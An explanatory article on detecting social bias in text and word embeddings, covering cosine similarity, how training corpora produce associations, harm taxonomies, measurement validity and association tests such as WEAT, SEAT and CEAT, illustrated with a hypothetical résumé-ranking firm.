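# Detecting social bias in learned embeddings and deciding which biases are harmful in an application

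## What embeddings are and how social bias gets into them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, a text, an image or a person's record, so that similar items get similar numbers. Many search engines, recommendation tools and classifiers use embeddings because software can compare two vectors far faster than it can compare two documents word by word. Embeddings also contain associations about gender, race, age, religion and class that come from the human writing in the training text. Some of these associations are useful, but others cause harm in some applications.

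The simplest use of embeddings is search. A search engine embeds the query and all the documents, then returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Many chatbots use the same step to fetch passages from a document store before they answer. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists duplicate detection, clustering and classification, where a second model takes the vector as its input. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page adds recommendation. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced that model in March. It puts text, images, video, audio and documents into one space, so a typed query can find a photograph.

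Embeddings are also used in hiring. A firm that receives several hundred résumés for each job it advertises can compute one vector for the advert and one for each résumé, then rank the résumés by how similar their vectors are to the advert's. A recruiter then reads from the top. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, calls embedding models the backbone of modern job and candidate matching.

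### Vectors and cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the firm's vectors had only two numbers each, and the advert was at (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A résumé at (4, 3) also has length 5, and the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A second résumé at (5, 0) gives 15/25 = 0.60 and ranks lower. A third at (8, 6) is twice as long as the first but also scores 0.96, because it points in the same direction and the cosine depends only on direction. The arithmetic is the same for real vectors, which have many more numbers.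 The two larger models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) produce 2,560 and 4,096 numbers per text.

A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, though. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that cosines from some simple linear models can be arbitrary, because they depend on technical training settings. In some models the vectors also crowd together in a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated sentences look similar. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, classed nine of nineteen models as crowded. When Yadav compared men's and women's biographies within the same profession, the average cosine was 0.38 in LaBSE and 0.78 in E5-Base, a difference she attributes largely to geometry rather than bias. Our firm can therefore rank by cosine within one model, but it cannot reuse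 that model's cut-off score in another.

### From word vectors to text embedding models

Word2vec and GloVe, the word embeddings that became popular after 2013, are static, meaning each word gets one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl of 840 billion words. The vectors covered 2.2 million distinct words, with 300 numbers for each. A static vector combines all the senses of a word, so "Will" the man's name and "Will" at the start of a question share the same numbers. For this reason, the researchers had to discard the least name-like names from one of their analyses.

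Later models, such as BERT, compute contextual vectors. They pass the whole text through a network in which each word's vector depends on the words around it, so "Will" gets different vectors in "Will Harris ran the warehouse" and "Will you travel?". The firm needs one vector per résumé, so a further step, called pooling, combines the word vectors into one. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) describes simple averaging. Models adapted from text-generating language models more often use the last word's vector, because in most of these networks a word's vector can draw only on that word and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text.

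Today's text embedding models usually start from a general language model in this way and then go through contrastive training. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and training pulls the vectors of each pair together while pushing those of unrelated texts apart. Zhang and colleagues give the standard formula. For a text x with a matching text y⁺ and unrelated texts y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on, training minimises

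loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is usually the cosine and τ, the "temperature", sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Take τ = 0.1 and a single unrelated text. If the match has a cosine of 0.6 and the unrelated text 0.5, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Shift the vectors until the cosines are 0.7 and 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.05. Training consists of a very large number of such shifts.

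The unrelated texts come from the other pairs in the same training batch, so they don't have to be collected separately. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which describes a Persian search model, notes that this makes large batches valuable, and E5 was trained with batches of 32,768. Some of the texts treated as unrelated will be good matches, which adds noise. The matching pairs come first from huge, easily collected sources (web page titles with their bodies, social media posts with their comments), then from smaller and cleaner collections. The choice of pairs determines what the model will treat as similar. If a firm trained the model further on its own job adverts, each paired with the résumés of the people it had hired, its past hiring decisions would define what counts as a match.

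### How a pattern in text becomes a pattern in vectors

GloVe is simple enough to follow all the way. Its training begins with a table of counts, X, in which the entry for words i and j records how often j turns up near i. It then looks for vectors such that, as nearly as possible,

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, uⱼ is a second vector for word j as a neighbour, and b and c are constants that largely account for how common each word is. Suppose "he" occurs near "physics" eight times as often as "she" does, in a newspaper where "he" is twice as common overall. The constants account for the factor of two. To fit the remaining factor of four, the dot product of the vector for "physics" with the vector for "he" has to be larger than its dot product with the vector for "she" by about log 4, or 1.4. The vectors therefore pick up an association between men and physics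 from the word counts alone.

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) traced a measured bias back to single documents. Their main corpus was 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They used an association test (WEAT) to measure whether science words lie closer to male words, relative to female words, than arts words do, and found a strong bias in this direction. An article's contribution to the bias is the test score with the article in the corpus minus the score without it.

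Retraining the embedding 1.4 million times was impractical. But the table of counts is the sum of one small table per article, so deleting an article means subtracting its table. The researchers approximated how this subtraction would change the few vectors that affect the score, then recomputed the score from those vectors. To check the approximation, they deleted whole sets of articles, retrained the embedding five times for each set, and compared the actual change in the score with the predicted change. The two agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985).

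Most articles had almost no effect on the bias, but removing the thousand that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed its direction. Removing randomly chosen sets of articles had no such effect. The articles that strengthened the link between men and science included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article on the pay and recognition of women in astronomy weakened the link. An article's content did not always predict its effect. For example, an events guide that mentioned an astronomy evening run by a women's science group strengthened the link.

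Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. They can still affect the result because the vectors have to fit all the co-occurrence counts at once with only 200 numbers per word, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors even if they never appear together. Searching for articles where the test words occur side by side would therefore miss these articles. In a smaller experiment on Simple English Wikipedia, deleting the ten documents ranked worst by a method based on direct counts lowered the bias score by 4%, while deleting the ten that Brunet and colleagues identified lowered it by 40%.

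Deleting the thousand articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the score partly because the score was fragile. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective lists, and a rare word's vector changes easily when a few of its occurrences are removed. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that deleting these articles reversed the newspaper's whole treatment of women in science. But fragility doesn't explain the whole effect, since deleting the ten thousand most influential articles, still under 1% of the corpus, also lowered the same score in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11.

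Current text embedding models have more stages between text and vector, and each can add bias. Yadav compared two ways of fine-tuning the same E5 model. Training it to tell relevant pairs from irrelevant ones left the similarity of men's and women's biographies almost unchanged, at 0.76. Training it to match targets generated by a "teacher" model (knowledge distillation), in this case the original E5 model, lowered the similarity to 0.60. On a second benchmark, the distilled model also showed stronger stereotypes about professions. But the drop in similarity was unstable, and sometimes became an increase, when she corrected for the overall shape of the embedding space. These results make it plausible that the fine-tuning method affects bias, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

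### Differences between models

Embedding models trained on different text and pairs, with different methods, should learn different associations, and comparisons find that they do. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, most of them commercial, on nearly sixty occupations. It scored how much more strongly each model linked an occupation with "woman" than with "man", and with "girl" than with "boy". The models generally linked "nurse" and "homemaker" more strongly with the female words, and "boss" and "manager" more strongly with the male words. But OpenAI's ada-002 and Meta's Llama-2-70b linked "CEO" more strongly with the female words, and Llama did so for every occupation on the list, including construction worker. Cohere's model linked "lawyer" more strongly with "man" than with "woman", but more strongly with "girl" than with "boy".

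The scores spanned a range of about 0.04 in one model and 0.7 in another. The general level and spread of cosines vary too much between models to conclude that the second is seventeen times as biased. When all occupations lean the same way, the most likely explanation is that "woman" is nearer to the middle of that model's space, which has little to do with occupations.

Newer comparisons also find that associations differ between models. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, by Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, reports that 63% of the 100,000 frequent words tested leaned female in an OpenAI model, compared with 14% in a Microsoft one. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) reports that some models place emoji with lighter skin tones nearer to positive words, while Gemma and Llama do the opposite. Models also share some associations. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in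 Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the Gemma and Qwen3 embeddings both place job adverts with assertive, "agentic" wording nearer to male words. A firm that changes its model may therefore get a different set of associations, which it can't identify from the old model's results.

### Three things called bias

All these findings concern associations between a group and an idea. Researchers also use "bias" to mean that someone could predict a person's group from the vector, or that the finished system treats groups differently. Much confusion in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

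The associations an embedding learns are often knowledge. A search engine has to connect "waitress" with women to answer questions about waitresses well. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of fifty occupation words in GloVe and the share of women in those occupations in the United States. They use "bias" for any prior information a system brings to a task and "prejudice" for the harmful kind, which they say can be identified only by its consequences.

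The harm an association does depends on how the vectors are used, even when the association seems to have no legitimate use. In the same vectors, typically African American names were further from pleasant words than European American names were, and it is hard to think of a search engine that needs this. The paper gives the example of a crude tool that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. Replacing a European American actor's name with an African American one lowers the rating. A tool that used the same vectors but ignored names would rate both reviews the same.

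Recoverable information is just as common. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) followed a BERT model through its training and found that a simple classifier could soon separate the vectors by gender, with the information spread over many of the numbers. Much of this information is useful. Someone searching for a women's refuge needs vectors that distinguish women from men, and the developer cannot easily keep that ability while deleting the rest. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) found that, in the search models it studied, some of the components that carried the gender signal also matched query terms to documents. Résumé ranking adds another difficulty, because the firm computes each résumé's vector without reference to any advert. The vector has to hold whatever a future advert might call for, so it also holds a good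 deal of information about the person.

Unequal results also depend on facts that the vectors don't contain. In the earlier example, the advert at (3, 4) and the résumé at (4, 3) had a cosine of 0.96. If replacing a man's name with a woman's on the résumé moves it to (4.8, 1.4), its length is still 5, but the products add up to 14.4 + 5.6 = 20 and the cosine drops to 0.80. The candidate keeps her place in the ranking if no one else scores between 0.80 and 0.96, but falls forty places if forty others do. Whether she then misses out on an interview depends on how far down the recruiter reads.

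## Describing the application and the possible harms before testing

An audit of an embedding should start with a written description of the application that uses it. The description should name the people the application affects, the decisions that depend on the embedding, and the steps by which an association in the embedding could change one of those decisions.

Suppose the firm that ranks résumés receives 400 for an advert, ranks them by cosine similarity and shows recruiters the top 40. The recruiters read only those 40 when choosing whom to interview. The vectors therefore determine which 360 résumés nobody reads, though not who gets the job. The lists may also shape the recruiters' idea of what a good candidate usually looks like.

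Now suppose the embedding places women's names slightly further from engineering words than men's names. A name is two or three words in a résumé of several hundred, and pooling mixes it with the rest, so a woman's name might lower the résumé's cosine by only 0.01. If five other résumés score within 0.01 below hers, hers would drop from 38th place to 43rd, where nobody reads it. The association would have no effect if the firm deleted names before embedding, or if recruiters read all 400 résumés. By writing down these steps, the firm can see where it could measure or interrupt the effect.

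### Kinds of harm

Most researchers start from a distinction between allocative and representational harm that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others introduced in 2017. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of jobs, loans, attention or other goods between groups. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recruitment tool that ranks women below similarly qualified men because its developers trained it only on men. A résumé ranker whose embedding puts women's names further from the job advert than men's would cause the same kind of harm.

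A system causes representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or another good. Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, describe a messaging app that suggests replies by comparing their vectors with the vector of the incoming message. If someone asks whether the engineer finished the project, the app might rank "Yes he did" above "Yes she did". That ranking would present engineers as men to the app's users, even though nobody loses a job.

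A system can also work worse for some groups. Language software such as grammatical parsers makes more errors on African-American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, than on standard American English. An embedding trained mostly on standard English could have the same fault, and a search engine that uses it could then find the right document less often for people who type queries in the dialect.

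Researchers classify this poorer service differently. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) puts unequal accuracy under allocative harm, while *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) counts it as representational. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, makes it a separate category called "quality-of-service" harm. It also adds interpersonal harms, such as harassment, and societal harms, such as growing inequality. An auditor who reports "no allocative harm" could therefore mean different things, and should say what the system did and to whom.

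In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does from its effects in the world. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as behaviours, and say the harm is that these behaviours entrench a hierarchy in which some groups have more status and opportunity than others. By their definitions, a stereotyping statement treats a group's members as alike and makes some trait, even a flattering one, a mark of belonging to the group. A demeaning statement disempowers a group by setting it apart, without making a trait a mark of belonging. An erasing statement ignores differences that matter, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

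This separation lets an auditor see which claims she can check from the output alone. She can check whether the firm's lists follow a stereotype, but to learn whether the lists change recruiters' beliefs, she would have to study the recruiters. Corvi and colleagues wrote their definitions for generated text, so the firm would have to adapt them to ranked lists, which contain no statements.

### Saying what is harmful, to whom and why

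Much research on bias skips this step. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them on embeddings. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason for concern and discussed only performance or similar matters. Thirty named allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Authors often measured stereotypes in the vectors and justified this by citing a possible effect on résumé filtering, which they didn't measure. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a sentence in the *New York Times* study by Brunet and colleagues that warns of "problematic biases" in hiring aids without explaining what the problem would be.

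The survey argues that researchers should treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, even when no one loses a job, and should give their reasons. Its main example is software that scores tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. This could lower people's opinion of the dialect, lead platforms to delete more of its speakers' posts, and push speakers to change how they write. Each of these claims specifies who is harmed and how, so others can dispute or check it.

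One remedy is the bias statement, a short passage explaining which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom, and which values the judgement rests on. In 2020, the Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP asked all authors for one and assigned each paper a reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences. Hardmeier and colleagues reprint a statement from a paper on gender and occupations in contextual embeddings. The statement describes the stereotype as a representational harm, mentions a further risk of unequal performance, and includes the belief that embeddings should not link gender with occupation at all. Readers may well disagree with that belief, since some of these links are useful, but the statement makes it explicit.

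Few researchers have followed the advice of Blodgett and colleagues. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found no working definition of bias in 155. Of those, 61 gave examples instead and 94 gave only a formula or metric. Just three of the papers reviewed defined bias with explicit reference to the advice. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) also finds vague accounts of harm in research on culture, and asks authors to begin by defining bias and naming the people concerned.

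A bias statement can also be too vague to help. The one in Orgad and Belinkov's *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) defines gender bias as whatever each metric measures. That suits a paper comparing metrics, but it wouldn't help the firm decide what to look for. The firm also can't call every difference between groups harmful. Ghosh and Wilson mention a model that offers flu vaccinations to older adults first, which treats age groups unequally for a good reason.

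### Bias as something to measure

The other remedy comes from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that nobody can directly observe fairness or a candidate's quality. Researchers infer them from what they can observe, and the inference can be wrong. For instance, American health programmes wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest needs, but used software that predicted costs. Black patients had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

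The firm has two measurements of this kind. It uses cosine similarity to measure how well an applicant suits the job, and its auditor will use some score to measure bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show how the first can fail. Imagine that each vector splits neatly into a part c that concerns qualifications and a part z that holds everything else, such as topic, style and length. For an advert a and a résumé r,

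cos(a, r) = (c_a · c_r + z_a · z_r) / (|a| × |r|)

If the z parts are much longer than the c parts, the z parts mostly determine the result. For example, if the advert has c = (1, 0) and z = (3, 0), an applicant with none of the right qualifications, c = (0, 1), who writes just like the advert, z = (3, 0), scores 9/10 = 0.90. An applicant with exactly the right qualifications, c = (1, 0), but a different style, z = (1.8, 2.4), scores 6.4/10 = 0.64 and ranks lower. Real vectors don't split this neatly, and Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that training on unlabelled text cannot guarantee such a split.

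The auditor should also check that her score is reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results when she repeats the test, and valid, meaning that it measures what she says it measures. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, each a matter of degree. For example, she might want to use a WEAT score, which compares how close men's and women's names lie to career words, to measure whether the ranking disadvantages women.

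| Aspect of validity | What the auditor would ask |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do career words cover what matters in a résumé, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same disadvantage that have proved sound? |
| Discriminant | Does the score also follow something unrelated, such as how rare the names are? |
| Predictive | Does it predict something outside the test, such as who reaches the top 40? |
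| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations, such as a larger disadvantage in male-dominated trades? |
| Consequential | What happens if the firm relies on it, for example by skipping other tests after a good score? |

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a procedure. The auditor narrows a broad concept to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument, and then questions the results. Because the definition is separate from the instrument, applicants and recruiters can argue about what counts as unfair without understanding the code. An instrument that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another, so the firm can't adopt a score validated on film reviews without checking that it is also valid for hiring.

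Other recent work applies the same ideas to particular instruments. *BiAxisBias* (2026) keeps the stereotypes in a test fixed and varies the test conditions, to measure how much of a language model's bias score comes from the instrument. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that a score for one concept can pass its accuracy checks while also encoding other attributes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same questions to language models used as judges, which matters if the firm has a model decide which applicants are qualified. Validating a score takes time, and the papers that Ghosh and Wilson counted as lacking definitions could hardly have started, since a score can't be valid for an undefined concept.

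### Choosing groups and signals

The attributes protected by local law are an obvious place to start, but existing research is a poor guide to which others to include. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 studied gender, 57 studied race or ethnicity, and very few covered castes, people who stutter or speakers of lesser-known dialects. Of the gender papers, 138 considered only men and women, often because the available data had only those two labels.

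The firm should instead ask both applicants and its own staff who applies for its jobs and who has lost out in its hiring before. If it recruits in India or among Indian emigrants, it should consider caste. Corvi and colleagues note that hierarchies can also be local to a workplace or depend on which university someone attended. Software can search for groups that nobody thought of, but it doesn't replace asking people.

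To test how the application treats a group, the auditor needs words in the text that indicate the group. Names are easy to swap, but a single name can suggest sex, ethnicity, age and class at once. Packer and colleagues warn that removing negative associations from 50 names would probably leave other names unchanged. The auditor therefore needs many names per group and should keep some back for a final check. Pronouns indicate gender more clearly, but they are rare in résumés. A women's college indicates education as well as gender, so the auditor must swap it for a college of similar standing.

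Changing the dialect is harder because it means rewriting the text, which may alter its meaning. Dialect also raises the distinction between bias against the people a text mentions and bias against the person who wrote it, which Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers blurred. The applicant's own group matters most to the firm.

The choice of signals can change the result. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found that bias scores for language models depended heavily on the word lists, the sentence templates and the way researchers extracted the vectors. The auditor should therefore choose her lists before she sees any scores. A test with names shows only how the system treats those names, and many Black applicants have names that no such list would include. When an audit compares real applicants, Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking them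 to state their own race or gender, because guessing it causes harms of its own.

An audit also needs to test combinations of groups. Suppose the 400 applicants include 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the top 40 includes 5 Black women, 15 Black men, 15 white women and 5 white men. The selection rate is 10% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would find no difference, even though Black women are selected at a third of the rate of Black men or white women.

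### Three harm statements for the résumé ranker

The firm can now write down what it is worried about in a form that a test could prove wrong:

1. A résumé with a typically African American name reaches the top 40 less often than the same résumé with a typically European American name. Black applicants then lose the chance of an interview for a reason that has nothing to do with the job.
2. Among applicants whom recruiters judge to be qualified without seeing the ranking, those who write in a non-standard dialect reach the top 40 less often than the others. The ranking serves them worse and costs them interviews, although the job doesn't require standard English.
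3. Replacing a man's name with a woman's moves a résumé up the list for nursing jobs and down the list for engineering jobs. The lists then repeat a stereotype to recruiters, even if men and women have the same selection rate across all adverts.

All three statements concern the list that recruiters see, because results there have a clear meaning. Orgad and Belinkov make this point with a similar system. A CV filter that passes over qualified women more often than qualified men is plainly harmful, but the consequences are unclear when a WEAT score shows men's names closer to career words and women's names closer to family words. The second statement would need a different reason if the job were copy-editing, where standard English is part of the work. The firm has to judge separately, partly on legal grounds, how large a gap must be before it acts.

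The statements change if a film service uses the same embedding to match viewers' requests with film descriptions. An actor's name might still lower a film's rank, but the viewer will probably find something else worth watching. Packer and colleagues make a similar point about a classifier whose scores for film reviews change with the names in them. This may not matter much to someone choosing a film for the evening, but it would if she used the scores to decide which actors to hire and what to pay them. Likewise, if the film service paid producers by the number of views, a lower rank would cost them money.

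Poorer service for people who write in dialect would still be a harm, though a smaller one than a lost interview. Erasure might matter more than in hiring. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman in a lesbian relationship who was tired of searching for lesbian weddings and finding straight ones. A film service could fail her in the same way. To avoid this, it needs vectors that carry information about sexual orientation, which the résumé ranker has no reason to use.

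## Testing for associations chosen in advance

Once the firm has written its harm statements, it can test the vectors. The simplest method is an association test, which checks whether one group's words or names lie closer to some attribute words than another group's do. The auditor chooses all the words, so she can find only associations she has already thought of. Most such tests are based on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), introduced in 2017.

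### How the WEAT works

The WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as quickly as they can. They are faster when the categories they have to pair seem to belong together. For example, they pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), the final version of the 2016 paper on GloVe, replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

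The test needs four lists of words. Two of them, X and Y, are the target sets, such as the names of two groups, and must be equally long. The other two, A and B, are the attribute sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a target word w is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

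Suppose A contains "joy" and "peace" and B contains "agony" and "war". If the name Emily has cosines of 0.30 and 0.26 with the pleasant words and 0.20 and 0.16 with the unpleasant ones, the means are 0.28 and 0.18, and its association is 0.10. The test then compares the two target sets in two ways:

test statistic = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

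The effect size, d, is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. Suppose X contains Emily and Greg, with invented associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains Lakisha and Jamal, with 0.02 and −0.02. The means, 0.08 and 0.00, differ by 0.08. The sample standard deviation of all four numbers, which divides by n − 1, is 0.052, so d is about 1.55. The population standard deviation, which divides by n, is 0.045 and gives a d of 1.79. The published formula has only "std-dev", so an auditor should state which one she used. The maximum d is 2 with the population version and 1.73 with the sample version when each set has two names.

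A permutation test then shows how easily such a gap could arise if the group labels were arbitrary. There are six ways to divide four names into a first pair and a second pair. The real division has a test statistic of 0.16, and the next largest is 0.08. Only one of the six divisions reaches 0.16, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The result is compatible with chance, even though most researchers would call the effect size very large.

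The formula in the 2017 paper counts only divisions whose statistic is strictly larger than the real one. Here that would give p = 0, which would suggest certainty from only four names per group. The paper's description in words also counts ties, and the auditor should too. The smallest p-value she can then get depends only on the length of her lists. It is 1/70 with four names per group and 1/12,870 with eight. With 25 names per group there are more than 126 trillion divisions, so software draws a random sample of them.

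### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychology experiments, which kept them from choosing words to suit the answer. They began with an uncontroversial association, that flowers are more pleasant than insects. An Implicit Association Test with 32 people had found this association with an effect size of 1.35, and the GloVe vectors gave 1.50. They then tested 32 typically European American and 32 typically African American names. The European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41.

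| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | d | p (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| The same groups, names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
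| The same résumé names | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Maths, arts words | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts words | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental, physical diseases | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

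The two rows with résumé names refer to a well-known field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered 1,300 job adverts with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the name, and candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In GloVe, the European American names are also closer to pleasant words. This match is suggestive, but the 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed without testing that closeness to pleasant words stands for an invitation to interview, and no one used the vectors to rank résumés.

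The effect sizes for people and for word vectors also aren't comparable, although both are called d. In an IAT, the p-value reflects how much people differ from one another. A test on GloVe vectors has no participants, only an average of what millions of people wrote, so its d and p-value reflect how much the chosen words differ. The usual labels for d (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) come from research on people, and it is unclear what they mean for a list of names.

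### What the effect size hides

If we divide all four associations in the example by ten, they become 0.010, 0.006, 0.002 and −0.002. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.08 to 0.008, but the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, so d is still 1.55. An auditor who sees only d can't tell whether the firm's résumés would move by 0.08 or 0.008 in cosine similarity. Also, if the names within each group all have nearly the same association, even a tiny gap between the groups brings d close to its maximum.

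Adding a constant to every association doesn't change d either. If we add 0.05 to each of the original numbers, they become 0.15, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.03, and both groups are now closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. If we subtract 0.15 instead, both are closer to unpleasant words. The effect size is 1.55 in all three cases, although most people would describe them differently.

The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), introduced in 2024, addresses this problem by reporting results at three levels. The top level is the ordinary WEAT. The middle level gives a separate effect size for each target set, showing whether it is more strongly associated with A or B. The bottom level gives the mean and spread of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set. In a test of young and old people's names, the top level showed a large effect in favour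 of the young. The middle level showed that both sets of names were more strongly associated with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", and that this association was stronger for the young names. Someone who saw only the top-level result might have concluded that the old people's names were more strongly associated with "unpleasant".

The bottom level also separates two cases that the middle level merges. A group can lean towards "pleasant" because it is close to the pleasant words or because it is unusually far from the unpleasant ones. The distinction matters for a résumé ranker because the firm ranks résumés by their cosine with one advert, without subtracting their cosine with a second.

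### Sentences, contexts and images

The WEAT needs one vector per word, which contextual models don't supply. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) therefore introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. It puts each word into short sentences with as little meaning of their own as possible, such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "There is love", then applies the WEAT calculation to the sentence vectors.

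Sentences also allow tests that single words don't. One SEAT test compared Black and white women's names with adjectives from the stereotype of the angry Black woman. Another was based on the psychological finding that people consider women who clearly succeed in male-dominated jobs less likeable than men who do. It put names into a sentence about an engineer with superior technical skills and compared it with sentences that described the engineer as likeable or hostile. Across seven encoders, the researchers found fairly good evidence of the first stereotype, mostly in older models, and none of the second after correcting for the number of tests. BERT showed few of the biases they looked for.

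Some of the results were too inconsistent to take at face value. Maths against arts and science against arts are nearly the same contrast, so they should give similar p-values, and with averaged GloVe vectors they did. In GPT, the p-value for maths was 0.89 and the one for science was quite different. The two also differed in BERT. Three tests of names and pleasantness used shorter and shorter lists, so their p-values should have risen as there was less evidence, but in an encoder called ELMo they fell. The words on a list may not have formed a single concept for these models, or the sentences containing them, which were meant to add no meaning, may have added some. The paper concludes that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence, so a company that reports a SEAT score near zero as proof of a fair model is misusing the test.

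*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) kept the sentences but also used the target word's vector within them. It ran 92 tests, including 21 on combinations such as race and gender. Depending on the model, 10% to 71% of these 21 tests showed a significant bias in the expected direction.

Still, a template is only one of many contexts in which a word can occur. In an example from *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020), BERT completed a sentence about what men or women excel in with "science" for men and "sports" for women. It completed a sentence about what the man or the woman is known for with "wit" for both. If a researcher had used only one of these sentences, the choice of sentence would have determined whether they found a stereotype.

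Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, replaces templates with real sentences, in this case from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every word on the four lists, collect comments that contain it and compute the word's vector in each.
2. Pick one of these vectors at random for every word and calculate d as in the WEAT.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, which gives 10,000 effect sizes.
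4. Combine them into a weighted average, in which each one counts for 1/(its own variance + the variance between samples).

The last step is a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ. Suppose two samples have effect sizes of 1.2 and 0.4, within-sample variances of 0.2 and 0.3, and a between-sample variance of 0.1. Each sample's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its within-sample and between-sample variances, so the weights are 1/0.3 and 1/0.4, or 3.33 and 2.5. The combined effect size is the weighted average, 0.86.

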